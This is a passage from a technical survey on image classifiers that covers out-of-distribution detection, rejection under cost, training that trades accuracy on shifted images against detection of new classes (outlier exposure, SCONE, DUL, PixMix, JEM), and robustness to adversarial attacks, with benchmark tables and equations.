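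CIFAR-10 networks show a similar effect. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used maximum softmax probability to separate CIFAR-10 pictures from CIFAR-100 pictures, house numbers and textures, without attacking the detector. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks detected pictures from the other datasets less well than ordinary networks did, while those trained against ℓ2 attacks did about as well as ordinary networks. Extra training data could improve detection in ordinary networks but didn't bring similar gains in the ℓ∞ networks.

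The difference between the norms may be due to the size of their budgets. The leaderboard's ℓ∞ budget of 8 steps lets an attacker move a CIFAR-10 picture more than three times as far in straight-line distance as its ℓ2 budget of 0.5 does. On ImageNet, where Krumpl and colleagues cover a range of budgets for each norm, ℓ2 training with a large budget also makes detection much worse.

Croce and colleagues found that most of the ℓ∞ networks were underconfident. Their average calibration error was 21%, compared with 4% for the ordinary network. Low confidence alone wouldn't reduce AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. AUROC falls when confidence in normal pictures drops further than confidence in foreign ones, so that the two overlap more. The RATIO network, which also trains on foreign pictures, detected them better than the ordinary network did, so adversarial training doesn't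 have to make detection worse.

### Transformers and models trained on text

Vision transformers at first looked like an exception, but earlier training may explain their results. Galil and colleagues found that several training methods produced transformers that detected foreign classes better than networks of any other design, though other methods did not. In the ImageNet test of Vaze and colleagues, the transformer also detected foreign classes better than its accuracy predicted, but it had already trained on some of those classes before its final training on the known ones. The same explanation may also apply to any network in the Galil study with earlier training on ImageNet-21k, the source of all the study's foreign classes.

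Krumpl and colleagues tested four vision transformers trained only on the 1,000 known classes. The transformers were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection. KNN and GRAM worked fairly well on them, while methods that adjust feature values did much worse. Four networks are too few to be conclusive, but the result supports the suspicion that the earlier transformers did better partly because their training had included the foreign classes.

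It's harder to say what counts as foreign for CLIP, because it learned from a vast collection of captioned web images that may well include viceroy butterflies. Galil and colleagues gave it only the names of the known classes and used its confidence as the score. A foreign picture is then one whose class isn't on the list, whether or not the training data included that class. One advantage is that an engineer can change the list without retraining anything. The best version of CLIP beat 96% of the other networks they tested, and it did best on the easier foreign classes.

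The controlled evidence for the rise and fall comes almost entirely from ResNet-50, and these benchmarks mainly test semantic shift. A high AUROC on them shows that a detector can reject images of new classes, but not how often it would also reject images of known classes in unfamiliar conditions, such as the foggy cat.

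## When a model should answer and when it should reject

Whether a model should answer or reject depends on what has changed in the picture rather than how much. A detector sensitive to any change would reject both the house number and the foggy cat, and a classifier unaffected by change would accept both.

### The cost of a wrong answer

In 1970 C. K. Chow published the optimal rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10, referring the picture to a person costs 1, and a right answer costs nothing. If the classifier's top class has a probability $p$ of being right, answering costs $10(1-p)$ on average. This is less than 1 only when $p$ is above 90%, so the system should refer any picture below that. In general, if $c$ is the cost of a referral divided by the cost of an error, Chow's rule is

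$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\text{reject} & \text{if }\max_k P(k\mid x)\le 1-c\\ \arg\max_k P(k\mid x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The cost can also vary from one input to another, as in the version that *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives.

With correct probabilities, the rule handles both pictures. If the classifier has a 95% chance of being right about the foggy cat, it should answer. It has no chance of being right about a house number, so it should reject it. When the system can't be sure whether a picture is foreign, the chance of a right answer is a product:

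$$P(\text{right}\mid x)=P(\text{known class}\mid x)\times P(\hat y\mid x,\text{known class}).$$

A softmax classifier estimates only the second factor. If it gives "ship" a probability of 98%, but the picture has a 50% chance of being foreign, the answer has a 49% chance of being right, so the system should refer the picture.

To apply the rule optimally, a system only needs to know which side of the threshold a probability falls on. With a threshold of 80%, for example, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore overstates the requirement when it objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But even the weaker requirement can fail when the data shifts, because confidence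 can stay above the threshold while accuracy falls far below it.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, measured this on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 36.2% of them correctly, yet 71.6% passed the confidence threshold that accepts 95% of normal pictures. Even if every correct answer passed, the system accepted wrong answers for at least 35 of every 100 pictures. At the costs above, the total is at least 380 per 100 pictures, compared with 100 for referring them all.

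### New classes or wrong answers

Averly and Chao propose that the detector should flag every picture the deployed classifier would get wrong, for whatever reason, whereas most researchers want it to flag pictures of new classes. Under their proposal, a detector for a CIFAR-10 classifier should always flag a house number, because CIFAR-10 has no class for it, but should flag a foggy cat only if the classifier mislabels it.

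Two older conventions, accepting all shifted pictures of known classes and rejecting all of them, are extreme cases of this definition. The first makes sense for a classifier that gets every such picture right, and the second for one that gets every one wrong. A version of CLIP got 60.6% of ImageNet-R right, so the first would let through errors on 39.4% of the pictures and the second would discard correct answers on 60.6%.

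Some researchers still expect detectors to reject all shifted pictures. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats ImageNet-R as out-of-distribution when testing detectors built on CLIP. It found that more training pictures didn't consistently improve detection, and suggests that strong generalisation makes the network confident on the shifted pictures. Some of that confidence may be justified, but the test counts all of it as failure.

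Averly and Chao found that the more accurate a network was on shifted pictures, the easier it was to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They measured this with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which tends to rise with accuracy anyway. A detector that accepts everything has an F1 score of 53% if the classifier gets 36.2% right and 75% if it gets 60.6% right, so at least part of the trend may come from the measure. Their comparison of detectors on the same network avoids this problem. Maximum softmax probability was generally the best at finding wrong answers on known classes, but no detector was consistently best at finding new classes.

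*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that a right answer can also be luck. If fog hides the animal completely, a ten-class classifier that guesses will be right one time in ten. Averly and Chao's definition would have the detector accept those lucky guesses. Chow's rule would reject the pictures, because it uses the 10% chance of a right answer rather than whether the guess was right.

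The usual definition is also hard to apply because it requires separating a new class from a new appearance. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) defines semantic shift as a change in a picture's low frequencies and covariate shift as a change in how its high frequencies depend on them. Fog mainly affects low frequencies, so it could count as a semantic shift under this definition, even though it doesn't change the class of the object in the picture.

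### Detection when shifted pictures count as normal

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a test in which the detector must accept shifted pictures of known classes as normal. For their digits benchmark, they trained a small network on MNIST. The normal test pictures included MNIST digits, digits from another handwritten collection, and house numbers from SVHN. The house numbers count as normal here because they show digits, though they would be foreign to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

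The table gives AUROC with and without the shifted digits. SEM is a score that Yang and colleagues designed for this setting.

| Foreign pictures | Maximum softmax, MNIST only | Maximum softmax, shifted digits included | SEM, MNIST only | SEM, shifted digits included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 88.8% | 32.5% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Clothing | 99.4% | 39.7% | 95.0% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 98.7% | 52.2% | 94.2% | 69.3% |

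An AUROC of 32.5% means the detector usually rates a letter as more normal than a digit. The letters share MNIST's plain style, unlike the house numbers. Yang and colleagues also tried a score that measures only style, using the mean and spread of each feature map in the network's first layer. This score reached at least 99.8% on every foreign set when only MNIST digits counted as normal. A detector could therefore pass the usual test without using any information about what the pictures show.

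SEM tries to remove style from the score. Let $h$ be the network's final features and $v$ the style measurements from its first layer. If $h$ contains content and style, and the two are independent, then $p(h)$ is the probability of the content multiplied by the probability of the style. Dividing by the second leaves the first:

$$s_{\text{SEM}}(x)=\log\frac{p(h)}{p(v)}.$$

Independence is a strong assumption, and SEM's results are uneven. On a chest X-ray benchmark that counts images from other hospitals as normal, SEM distinguished CT scans from normal images with an AUROC of 99.5%, compared with 11.3% for maximum softmax probability. But it reached only 52.5% on CIFAR-10 photographs, even though they look nothing like X-rays.

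The falls in the table partly reflect how Yang and colleagues defined the task. House numbers make up 57% of the normal pictures, and a small network trained on MNIST probably misreads many of them. Under Averly and Chao's definition, a detector should reject the pictures that the network misreads. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) avoids this objection by separately testing detectors on shifted pictures that the classifier gets right. All seven detectors still confused these with pictures of new classes, so rejecting a large share of the new-class pictures also meant rejecting many correct answers.

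More recent tests shift the pictures of new classes as well as those of known classes. This is more realistic, because conditions such as fog affect both, and it prevents a detector from succeeding by treating a difference in style as a sign of a new class. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) builds such a test from variants of ImageNet. *TrustLoRA* (2025) aims to reject both new classes and misclassified known ones, and reports that shifts in the known classes make new classes harder to detect.

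### How training on outliers can harm accuracy

A post-hoc detector leaves the classifier's training unchanged. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be unconfident on pictures that belong to none of its classes, which can also change its answers on shifted pictures of known classes. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) measured this on CIFAR-10 pictures with added Gaussian noise, where accuracy was 87.4% for an ordinary network and 72.6% for one trained with outlier exposure. Both scored about 96% on clean pictures, so testing only on those would not reveal the loss.

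The size of the loss depends on the outliers. In that test they came from a reduced-size version of ImageNet, which includes known classes such as cats and trucks. If these pictures were not removed, the network was trained to give uncertain predictions for known classes in an unfamiliar style. With another outlier collection, TIN-597, accuracy on noisy pictures was 80.5%. When 200 ImageNet classes were normal and the other 800 served as outliers, the loss was only 0.1 points, though detection also improved little. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, confirmed the side effect on CIFAR-10, where outlier exposure with TIN-597 reduced accuracy on their shifted data sets by more than 10%.

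Zhang and colleagues explain the loss with a lower bound. Let $L_{\text{out}}$ be the penalty in outlier exposure. Its smallest value is $\log K$, which it reaches when the network gives all $K$ classes equal probability. The expected loss on shifted pictures then satisfies

$$R_{\text{shift}}(\theta)\;\ge\;C-\sqrt2\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{new}}}\big[L_{\text{out}}(\theta,x)-\log K\big]^{1/2}-2d.$$

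Here $p_{\text{new}}$ is the distribution of pictures from new classes and $C$ is a constant that depends on the data and the type of classifier. The term $d$ measures how much more two classifiers of that type can disagree on shifted pictures than on pictures from new classes. If $d$ is small, a classifier that has low confidence on new classes must also have low confidence on shifted pictures. As training reduces the penalty, the middle term shrinks and the lower bound rises.

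The bound proves less than the word "dilemma" in the paper's title suggests. A flexible network may be able to treat foggy cats and house numbers very differently, which makes $d$ large and the bound too weak to matter. Zhang and colleagues reply that foreign pictures are so diverse that some will resemble shifted normal ones. The bound also concerns loss, not accuracy. If a network shown a cat gives "cat" 11% and every other class slightly less, its loss is high but it still classifies the picture correctly.

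Their remedy, decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL), separates doubt about the class from doubt about whether the picture is foreign. The network outputs a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class. The class probabilities are $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the $\alpha_k$. These numbers also define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how certain the network is about the probabilities. Outputs of (90, 10) and (9, 1) both give 90% for the first class, but the second pair gives a much wider distribution. The network can therefore lower $\alpha_0$ to signal that a picture is foreign without changing the class probabilities.

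DUL starts from a trained classifier and fine-tunes it with

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{out}}}\Big[\lambda\max\big(0,\,H_0+m-H\big)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}\big)\Big].$$

$H$ measures the width of the Dirichlet distribution and $H_0$ is its value before fine-tuning, so the $\lambda$ term widens the distribution on outliers by a margin $m$. The $\gamma$ term keeps the class probabilities $p_\theta$ close to their original values $p_{\theta_0}$.

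Zhang and colleagues also added the $\gamma$ term to two older methods, outlier exposure and a method that trains the energy score to be lower on outliers.

| Training, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data | Accuracy on noisy pictures | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| Outlier exposure, class probabilities held | 87.4% | 29.6% |
| Energy training | 79.0% | 3.6% |
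| Energy training, class probabilities held | 87.5% | 6.2% |
| DUL | 88.0% | 5.9% |

Outlier exposure loses most of its benefit when the class probabilities have to stay the same, because it uses those probabilities to detect foreign pictures. Energy training keeps most of its benefit, because the network can lower all its logits together without changing the probabilities. This is good evidence that much of the conflict comes from using the same output both to classify pictures and to detect foreign ones.

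### SCONE: learning from what the system receives

Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, use unlabelled pictures that a system collects after deployment. Their method, SCONE, treats these as a mixture of normal pictures, shifted pictures of known classes and pictures of new classes:

$$P_{\text{wild}}=(1-\pi_c-\pi_s)P_{\text{in}}+\pi_cP_{\text{cov}}+\pi_sP_{\text{sem}}.$$

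Nobody tells the system which picture belongs to which group. It also has the original labelled training set.

SCONE uses the energy $E(x)=-\log\sum_ke^{z_k}$, the negative of the energy score, and rejects a picture when $E(x)$ is above zero. An earlier method, WOODS, trains the network to reject as many of the mixed pictures as possible while accepting nearly all the labelled ones. This works if the mixture contains only normal and foreign pictures. If it also contains noisy cats, the training pushes the network to reject those too and makes its class probabilities on them more even.

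SCONE adds a margin $\eta<0$, which forces the energy of normal pictures well below the threshold. With $m$ mixed pictures $\tilde x_i$ and $n$ labelled ones $x_j$, the problem is

$$\begin{aligned}\min_\theta\;&\frac1m\sum_i\mathbf 1[E(\tilde x_i)\le0]\\ \text{subject to}\;&\frac1n\sum_j\mathbf 1[E(x_j)\ge\eta]\le\alpha,\qquad\frac1n\sum_j\mathbf 1[\hat y(x_j)\ne y_j]\le\tau.\end{aligned}$$

The objective still rejects as much of the mixture as possible. The first constraint allows at most a share $\alpha$ of the labelled pictures to miss the margin, and the second limits classification errors. In training, smooth functions replace the counts. Setting $\eta=0$ gives WOODS.

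Bai and colleagues explain the margin with two classes whose logits are $r/2$ and $-r/2$, so that the sign of $r$ decides the answer. An energy below $\eta$ forces $|r|$ above $2(-\eta-\log2)$. Suppose every shifted picture has features within $\delta$ of a normal picture of the same class, and $r$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Moving from one picture to the other then changes $r$ by at most $L\delta$. If

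$$\eta<-\log2-\tfrac12L\delta,$$

this change is too small to reverse the sign, so the classifier gets the shifted picture right. The argument says nothing about rejecting foreign pictures, however. With logits of $r/2$ and $-r/2$, the energy can never rise above $-\log2$, so this simplified model accepts everything.

The evidence that SCONE can do both jobs is experimental. In the main experiment, the mixture was 40% normal CIFAR-10 pictures, 50% CIFAR-10 pictures with Gaussian noise and 10% pictures of house numbers.

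| Training | Accuracy on noisy pictures | Accuracy on clean pictures | FPR95, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.1% | 94.8% | 35.6% |
| Outlier exposure on the mixture | 37.6% | 94.7% | 0.8% |
| WOODS (η = 0) | 52.8% | 94.9% | 2.1% |
| SCONE, η = −2 | 58.5% | 95.0% | 3.2% |
| SCONE, η = −10 | 84.7% | 94.7% | 10.9% |
| SCONE, η = −50 | 84.6% | 94.8% | 19.2% |

SCONE beats ordinary training at both tasks, but WOODS is better at detecting house numbers. Increasing the margin beyond 10 makes detection worse without improving accuracy. Outlier exposure does worse here than it would in normal use, because it treated the whole mixture as foreign when only a tenth of it was.

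The mixture also contained the same kind of noise as the test. When Bai and colleagues left the noisy pictures out of the mixture, SCONE's accuracy on them was 76.5%, hardly better than ordinary training. SCONE therefore helps a network adapt to conditions included in its training, but there is little evidence that it prepares the network for unfamiliar ones. When Zhang and colleagues used the reduced ImageNet pictures as outliers, SCONE's accuracy on noisy pictures was 78.8%, well below the 87.4% of ordinary training.

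### Whether the conflict is inherent

The loss of accuracy on shifted pictures seems to come mainly from particular training objectives, since holding the class probabilities fixed removes it in the CIFAR-10 tests. Post-hoc methods can also avoid most of the loss. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested several that adjust a trained network's features, and their average accuracy on common corruptions was about the same as the unmodified network's.

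A more fundamental problem is that the training data may not contain the information needed to decide which changes to reject. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) studies when an algorithm can learn to detect new classes. It gives a necessary condition for learning and proves that learning is impossible in several settings.

A short argument shows why some condition is necessary. Let $R_{\text{in}}(f)$ be a classifier's risk on normal pictures, including the cost of rejecting them, and $R_{\text{out}}(f)$ its risk on foreign ones. If a share $\pi$ of pictures is foreign, the total is

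$$R_\pi(f)=(1-\pi)R_{\text{in}}(f)+\pi R_{\text{out}}(f).$$

An algorithm that trains only on normal pictures produces the same $f$ whatever $\pi$ is. To approach the lowest possible risk for every $\pi$, $f$ must therefore come close to both the lowest $R_{\text{in}}$ and the lowest $R_{\text{out}}$. No classifier can do this if some pictures could be either normal or foreign, because accepting them raises $R_{\text{out}}$ and rejecting them raises $R_{\text{in}}$. The better choice depends on how common foreign pictures are.

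Fang and colleagues note that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) turns several of the negative results into positive ones by relaxing the definition of learning, so that the amount of training data required can vary from case to case.

A model that should accept shifted pictures as normal also has to learn which changes are acceptable. Clear photographs of cats don't show that it should accept a cat in fog but reject a lynx. An engineer has to supply that information, for example by training on altered pictures with their original labels or by collecting pictures in the new conditions.

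The network's features may also lack the information needed to detect foreign inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 53.7%, because the network's training task didn't require features that distinguish dogs from cats. They also trained linear detectors on both normal and foreign ImageNet features, an advantage that real detectors don't have. Even with a very large vision transformer trained on internet-scale data, the AUROC stayed more than 5 points short of perfect on a set of new classes. They conclude that engineers should choose between generalisation and detection. Their results show that ordinary classifiers are a poor basis for detection, but the DUL results suggest that this choice isn't always necessary.

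Recent joint methods try to get the missing information from the data a system receives during use. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) extends SCONE to conditions that change over time. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) keeps one typical feature vector for normal pictures and another for foreign ones, and updates both with each new batch. If fog gathers gradually, both vectors can shift with it. The detector can then keep comparing foggy cats with foggy house numbers without new labels or changes to the network's weights.

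## Training methods that aim at all three

SCONE trains one network to handle shifted images and new classes, but not attacks. Karunanayake and colleagues use the term "unified robustness" for methods that handle both foreign inputs and attacks on the classifier, but their definition leaves out shifts such as fog. To show that a method achieves all three goals, researchers have to measure all three on the same trained network. If one network resists attacks and another detects foreign inputs, those results don't show that a single network can do both. A single network may not be able to, because adversarial training with a large perturbation budget makes a network harder to attack but worse at the other two tasks.

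Measured robustness also depends on the strength of the attack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with two other attacks and counts a picture as robust only if all four fail. Some classifiers withstood individual attacks, but at least one attack worked well against every classifier. AutoAttack remains a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). The robustness figures for the methods below come from PGD and a few other attacks, so they are less reliable than AutoAttack scores.

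### PixMix: fractals in the training pictures

Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, changed only the training pictures. For a photo of a cat, the method works as follows:

1. Half the time, apply a random standard alteration, such as a rotation.
2. Choose a random number of mixing rounds, from zero to four.
3. In each round, take either a newly altered copy of the same photo or a picture from a separate mixing set, and blend it in by addition or multiplication with random weights.
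4. Train on the result with the label "cat".

The mixing set contains 14,230 fractals from an art website and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are pictures generated to make one unit of a network respond as strongly as possible. Hendrycks and colleagues expected fractals to be more useful than random noise because fractals have contours and repeated shapes, while noise adds variety to the training data but little structure.

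The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. For each method, all the figures come from a single trained network. The attack is PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 2, a quarter of the usual size.

| Training | Error on corrupted pictures | Error under attack | Calibration error on corrupted pictures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.4% | 91.3% | 22.7% | 91.9% |
| MixUp | 21.0% | 93.3% | 12.1% | 88.2% |
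| AutoAugment | 22.2% | 95.1% | 14.8% | 93.2% |
| AugMix | 12.4% | 86.8% | 9.4% | 89.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 25.1% | 92.9% | 13.0% | 98.4% |
| PixMix | 9.5% | 82.1% | 3.7% | 97.0% |

PixMix improves every measure and, without training on labelled outliers, almost matches outlier exposure at anomaly detection. The gains are similar on CIFAR-100, where error on corrupted images falls from 50.0% to 30.5% and anomaly-detection AUROC rises from 77.7% to 89.3%.

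The adversarial gain is much less impressive than the others. An error of 82.1% means that the network classified 17.9% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 8.7% for the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 45.8% correctly when the attack was allowed perturbations four times as large. On ImageNet, accuracy under the small attack fell to zero for every method tested. Hendrycks and colleagues reported no stronger attack, but one could not have lowered their method's accuracy much further.

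The PixMix paper's experiments with different mixing sets suggest that the small gain against attacks comes mainly from feature visualisations. When CIFAR-100 pictures were blended only with altered copies of themselves, error on corrupted pictures still fell to 34.1% and AUROC rose to 86.5%, which is most of PixMix's improvement on both. Error under attack stayed at 96.7%, compared with 96.8% for the ordinary network. Adding fractals lowered it to 95.5%, and adding feature visualisations instead lowered it to 91.5%. Making a feature visualisation means adjusting a picture to increase a network's response, which is close to what PGD does, so these pictures may act as a weak form of adversarial training, though no experiment in the paper tests this.

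The detection gain also depends on the foreign pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues give separate results for a network trained to recognise scenes:

| Foreign pictures | Ordinary | Outlier exposure | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.2% | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| Black-and-white noise | 47.7% | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Artificial blobs | 41.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Textures | 66.6% | 91.4% | 80.3% |
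| House numbers | 96.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 63.0% | 86.5% | 71.5% |
| Unfamiliar scenes | 61.5% | 63.1% | 62.3% |

PixMix raises the average AUROC from 64.2% to 87.6%, but more than four fifths of that increase comes from the three artificial sets. On the set of unfamiliar scenes, which is the most similar to the training data, AUROC rises by less than one point.

Compared with ordinary training on ImageNet, PixMix lowered clean error from 23.9% to 22.6% and raised AUROC for anomaly detection from 79.7% to 85.7%. It also reduced errors in fog and at low contrast, where adversarial training usually increases them. EDSR, a noise-based method, did about as well as PixMix on the corruption benchmark, but its AUROC was 71.7%, eight points below ordinary training. Better performance on corrupted images therefore doesn't guarantee better anomaly detection.

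### Joint energy-based models

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, started from the classifier's output instead of its training pictures. They interpreted the logits $z_k(x)$ as a probability model of pictures and labels together:

$$p_\theta(x,y)=\frac{e^{z_y(x)}}{Z},\qquad p_\theta(x)=\frac{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}{Z}.$$

$Z$ is an unknown constant that makes the probabilities over all possible pictures add up to one. Dividing the first expression by the second removes it and gives the usual softmax probability of the label. Taking the logarithm of the second gives

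$$\log p_\theta(x)=s_{\text{energy}}(x)-\log Z,$$

so the energy score ranks pictures by their probability density under this model.

Ordinary training doesn't make that density realistic, because its loss stays the same if all the logits for a picture rise or fall together. A joint energy-based model (JEM) trains the density as well:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_0}\big[L(\theta,x,y)-s_{\text{energy}}(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim p_\theta}\big[s_{\text{energy}}(\tilde x)\big].$$

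$L$ is the usual classification loss. The second term raises the score of real pictures, and the third lowers the score of pictures $\tilde x$ that the model generates. These generated pictures stay fixed while the weights change. The third term is needed because the gradient of $\log Z$ equals the average gradient of the score over pictures the model generates.

To generate such a picture, JEM starts from noise or from a picture it generated earlier, then takes 20 steps that raise the energy score, adding a little noise each time. Grathwohl and colleagues note that this resembles adversarial training, which also uses gradients to construct a picture that produces a strong response and then trains the network to respond less to it.

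JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 93.6% for the same network design without density training. On CIFAR-100 its calibration was nearly perfect, at a cost of two points of accuracy. The detection results, given here as AUROC, are mixed:

| Network and score | House numbers | Blended CIFAR-10 pictures | CIFAR-100 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximum softmax probability | 93% | 77% | 85% | 62% |
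| JEM, maximum softmax probability | 89% | 75% | 87% | 79% |
| JEM, density | 67% | 65% | 67% | 75% |
| JEM, gradient of the log density | 83% | 78% | 82% | 79% |

JEM trains the density directly, but on three of the four sets the density detects out-of-distribution pictures less well than the ordinary network's softmax score. Grathwohl and colleagues suggest that this is because a picture can have high density but lie on a narrow peak, where the model would almost never generate it. The gradient score, which measures how quickly the density changes around a picture, works better than the density. With maximum softmax probability, JEM detects these pictures better on average than the ordinary network, but only because of its large gain on faces.

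The attack tests were careful for 2019. JEM can move an input image towards higher density for a few steps before classifying it, which may undo an attack. Grathwohl and colleagues gave PGD the gradients through these steps and averaged them over several runs, because the steps are random. They ran PGD with 40 iterations and 20 random starts, and also tried two attacks that don't use gradients. PGD did more damage than the gradient-free attacks, which is evidence that the defence didn't work simply by masking gradients.

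JEM was more robust than the ordinary network even without the extra steps, and the steps helped further. It resisted both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks without training against either, though it was less robust than adversarially trained networks at many attack budgets. The tests predate AutoAttack. They used only 300 pictures because the attacks took a lot of computation, so a robust accuracy of 50% would have a margin of error of about six points either way.

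Another experiment altered noise until a network classified it as a car with more than 90% confidence. With the ordinary network, the resulting pictures still looked like noise, while those made with JEM developed recognisable parts of cars. This suggests that density training helps with overconfidence on inputs far from the training data, which makes ordinary detectors easy to fool, but the evidence is only a handful of pictures.

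JEM can't yet count as a method for all three problems, because Grathwohl and colleagues didn't test it on common corruptions. It is also hard to train. Their networks regularly diverged and had to be restarted with different settings.

### Pre-training and self-supervision

Pre-training means training a network on a larger data set before it learns its main task. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) trained a network adversarially on ImageNet pictures shrunk to the size of CIFAR pictures, then briefly on CIFAR-10, again adversarially. Pre-training without attacks, or with attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class, didn't make the network substantially robust.

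The gain didn't depend much on including the CIFAR-10 classes in pre-training. In a check on smaller networks, removing 153 related classes from the ImageNet data reduced robust accuracy by only about one point. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried adversarially training only the last layer on CIFAR-10, and robust accuracy reached 46.6%, slightly above the 45.8% from full adversarial training from scratch. Robust features can therefore transfer from one data set to another.

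Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, needed no extra data. They turned each training picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the network to predict the angle as well as the class. This is self-supervised learning, because the angle serves as a label that no person has to supply. The combined loss is

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda L_{\text{rot}}(\theta,x),$$

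where $L_{\text{rot}}$ is the loss on the angles. A zebra's stripes are enough to identify it, but predicting whether it is upside down requires information about its shape, so the extra task should reduce the network's reliance on texture.

The main results for both methods on CIFAR-10 come from networks with different kinds of training:

| Added method | Main training | Measure | Without | With |
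|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pre-training | Adversarial | Accuracy under PGD, budget 8 | 45.8% | 57.4% |
| Ordinary pre-training | Ordinary | AUROC | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Rotation prediction | Adversarial | Accuracy under PGD, budget 8 | 44.8% | 50.4% |
| Rotation prediction | Ordinary | Accuracy on corrupted pictures | 72.3% | 76.9% |
| Rotation prediction | Ordinary | AUROC | 91.4% | 96.2% |

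Both methods seem to be useful additions to existing training. But some networks resisted attacks and others detected out-of-distribution images, so the results don't show that one network can have all the gains. An adversarially trained network with rotation prediction might still do worse on foggy images than an ordinary network.

Rotation prediction also improves detection unevenly. FPR95 on house numbers fell from 25.7% to 2.7%, but on CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much more like CIFAR-10's, it fell only from 45.9% to 44.9%. The detector's score included how well the network predicted each test picture's rotation, so some of the improvement may come from the new score rather than from better features.

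Both robustness results used PGD with 20 steps. In the rotation study, Hendrycks and colleagues also tried 100 steps and an attack that doesn't use gradients, and neither lowered accuracy noticeably more. Adding rotation prediction to standard adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 5.6 points, but adding it to TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training, raised it by only 1.2. Both papers appeared before AutoAttack, so 57.4% and 50.4% are best treated as upper estimates.

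### Is robustness a single property?

If robustness were one property, a method that helped with one kind of shift would usually help with others. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested this within OOD generalisation alone. They examined four proposed remedies: larger networks, self-attention (layers that relate distant parts of a picture), altering training pictures in more varied ways, and pre-training on more data. Their new test sets included ImageNet-R, the collection of artistic renditions.

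| Network | Error on photographs | Error on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| With pre-training on ten times as much labelled data | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| With self-attention | 7.0% | 63.2% |
| With ℓ∞ adversarial training, budget 4 | 25.1% | 68.6% |
| With AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| With DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8% | 58.7% |

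"The Many Faces of Robustness" introduced DeepAugment, which passes images through another network while randomly disturbing that network's internal calculations. The distorted images keep their content but have unusual textures. Training on them helps a classifier recognise objects in paintings and embroidery, where the textures also differ from those in photographs.

The choice of measure changes how the methods rank. Adversarial training has the smallest gap between the two error rates, 43.5 points, but the highest error on renditions. Its gap is small because its error on ordinary photographs is also high.

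Hendrycks and colleagues then trained networks on photographs of shopfronts in North America and tested them on photographs from France, where buildings and shop designs look different. Error rates roughly doubled. None of the ways of altering the training pictures helped much, including those that had worked on artistic renditions.

Their results also suggest that gains on artificial corruptions can carry over to real conditions when the two shifts change pictures in similar ways. Training on altered pictures improved accuracy on renditions, and performance on the artificial blur in ImageNet-C tracked performance on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. If OOD generalisation isn't a single property, there is little reason to expect one number to summarise all three problems. PixMix does well on corruptions and renditions, but those results don't establish how it would do on photographs of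 French shopfronts.

### Larger networks and broader data

Training larger models on more data might bring gains similar to PixMix's without a special training method. Scale doesn't explain PixMix's gains on CIFAR, because the compared networks had the same size and the same labelled data.

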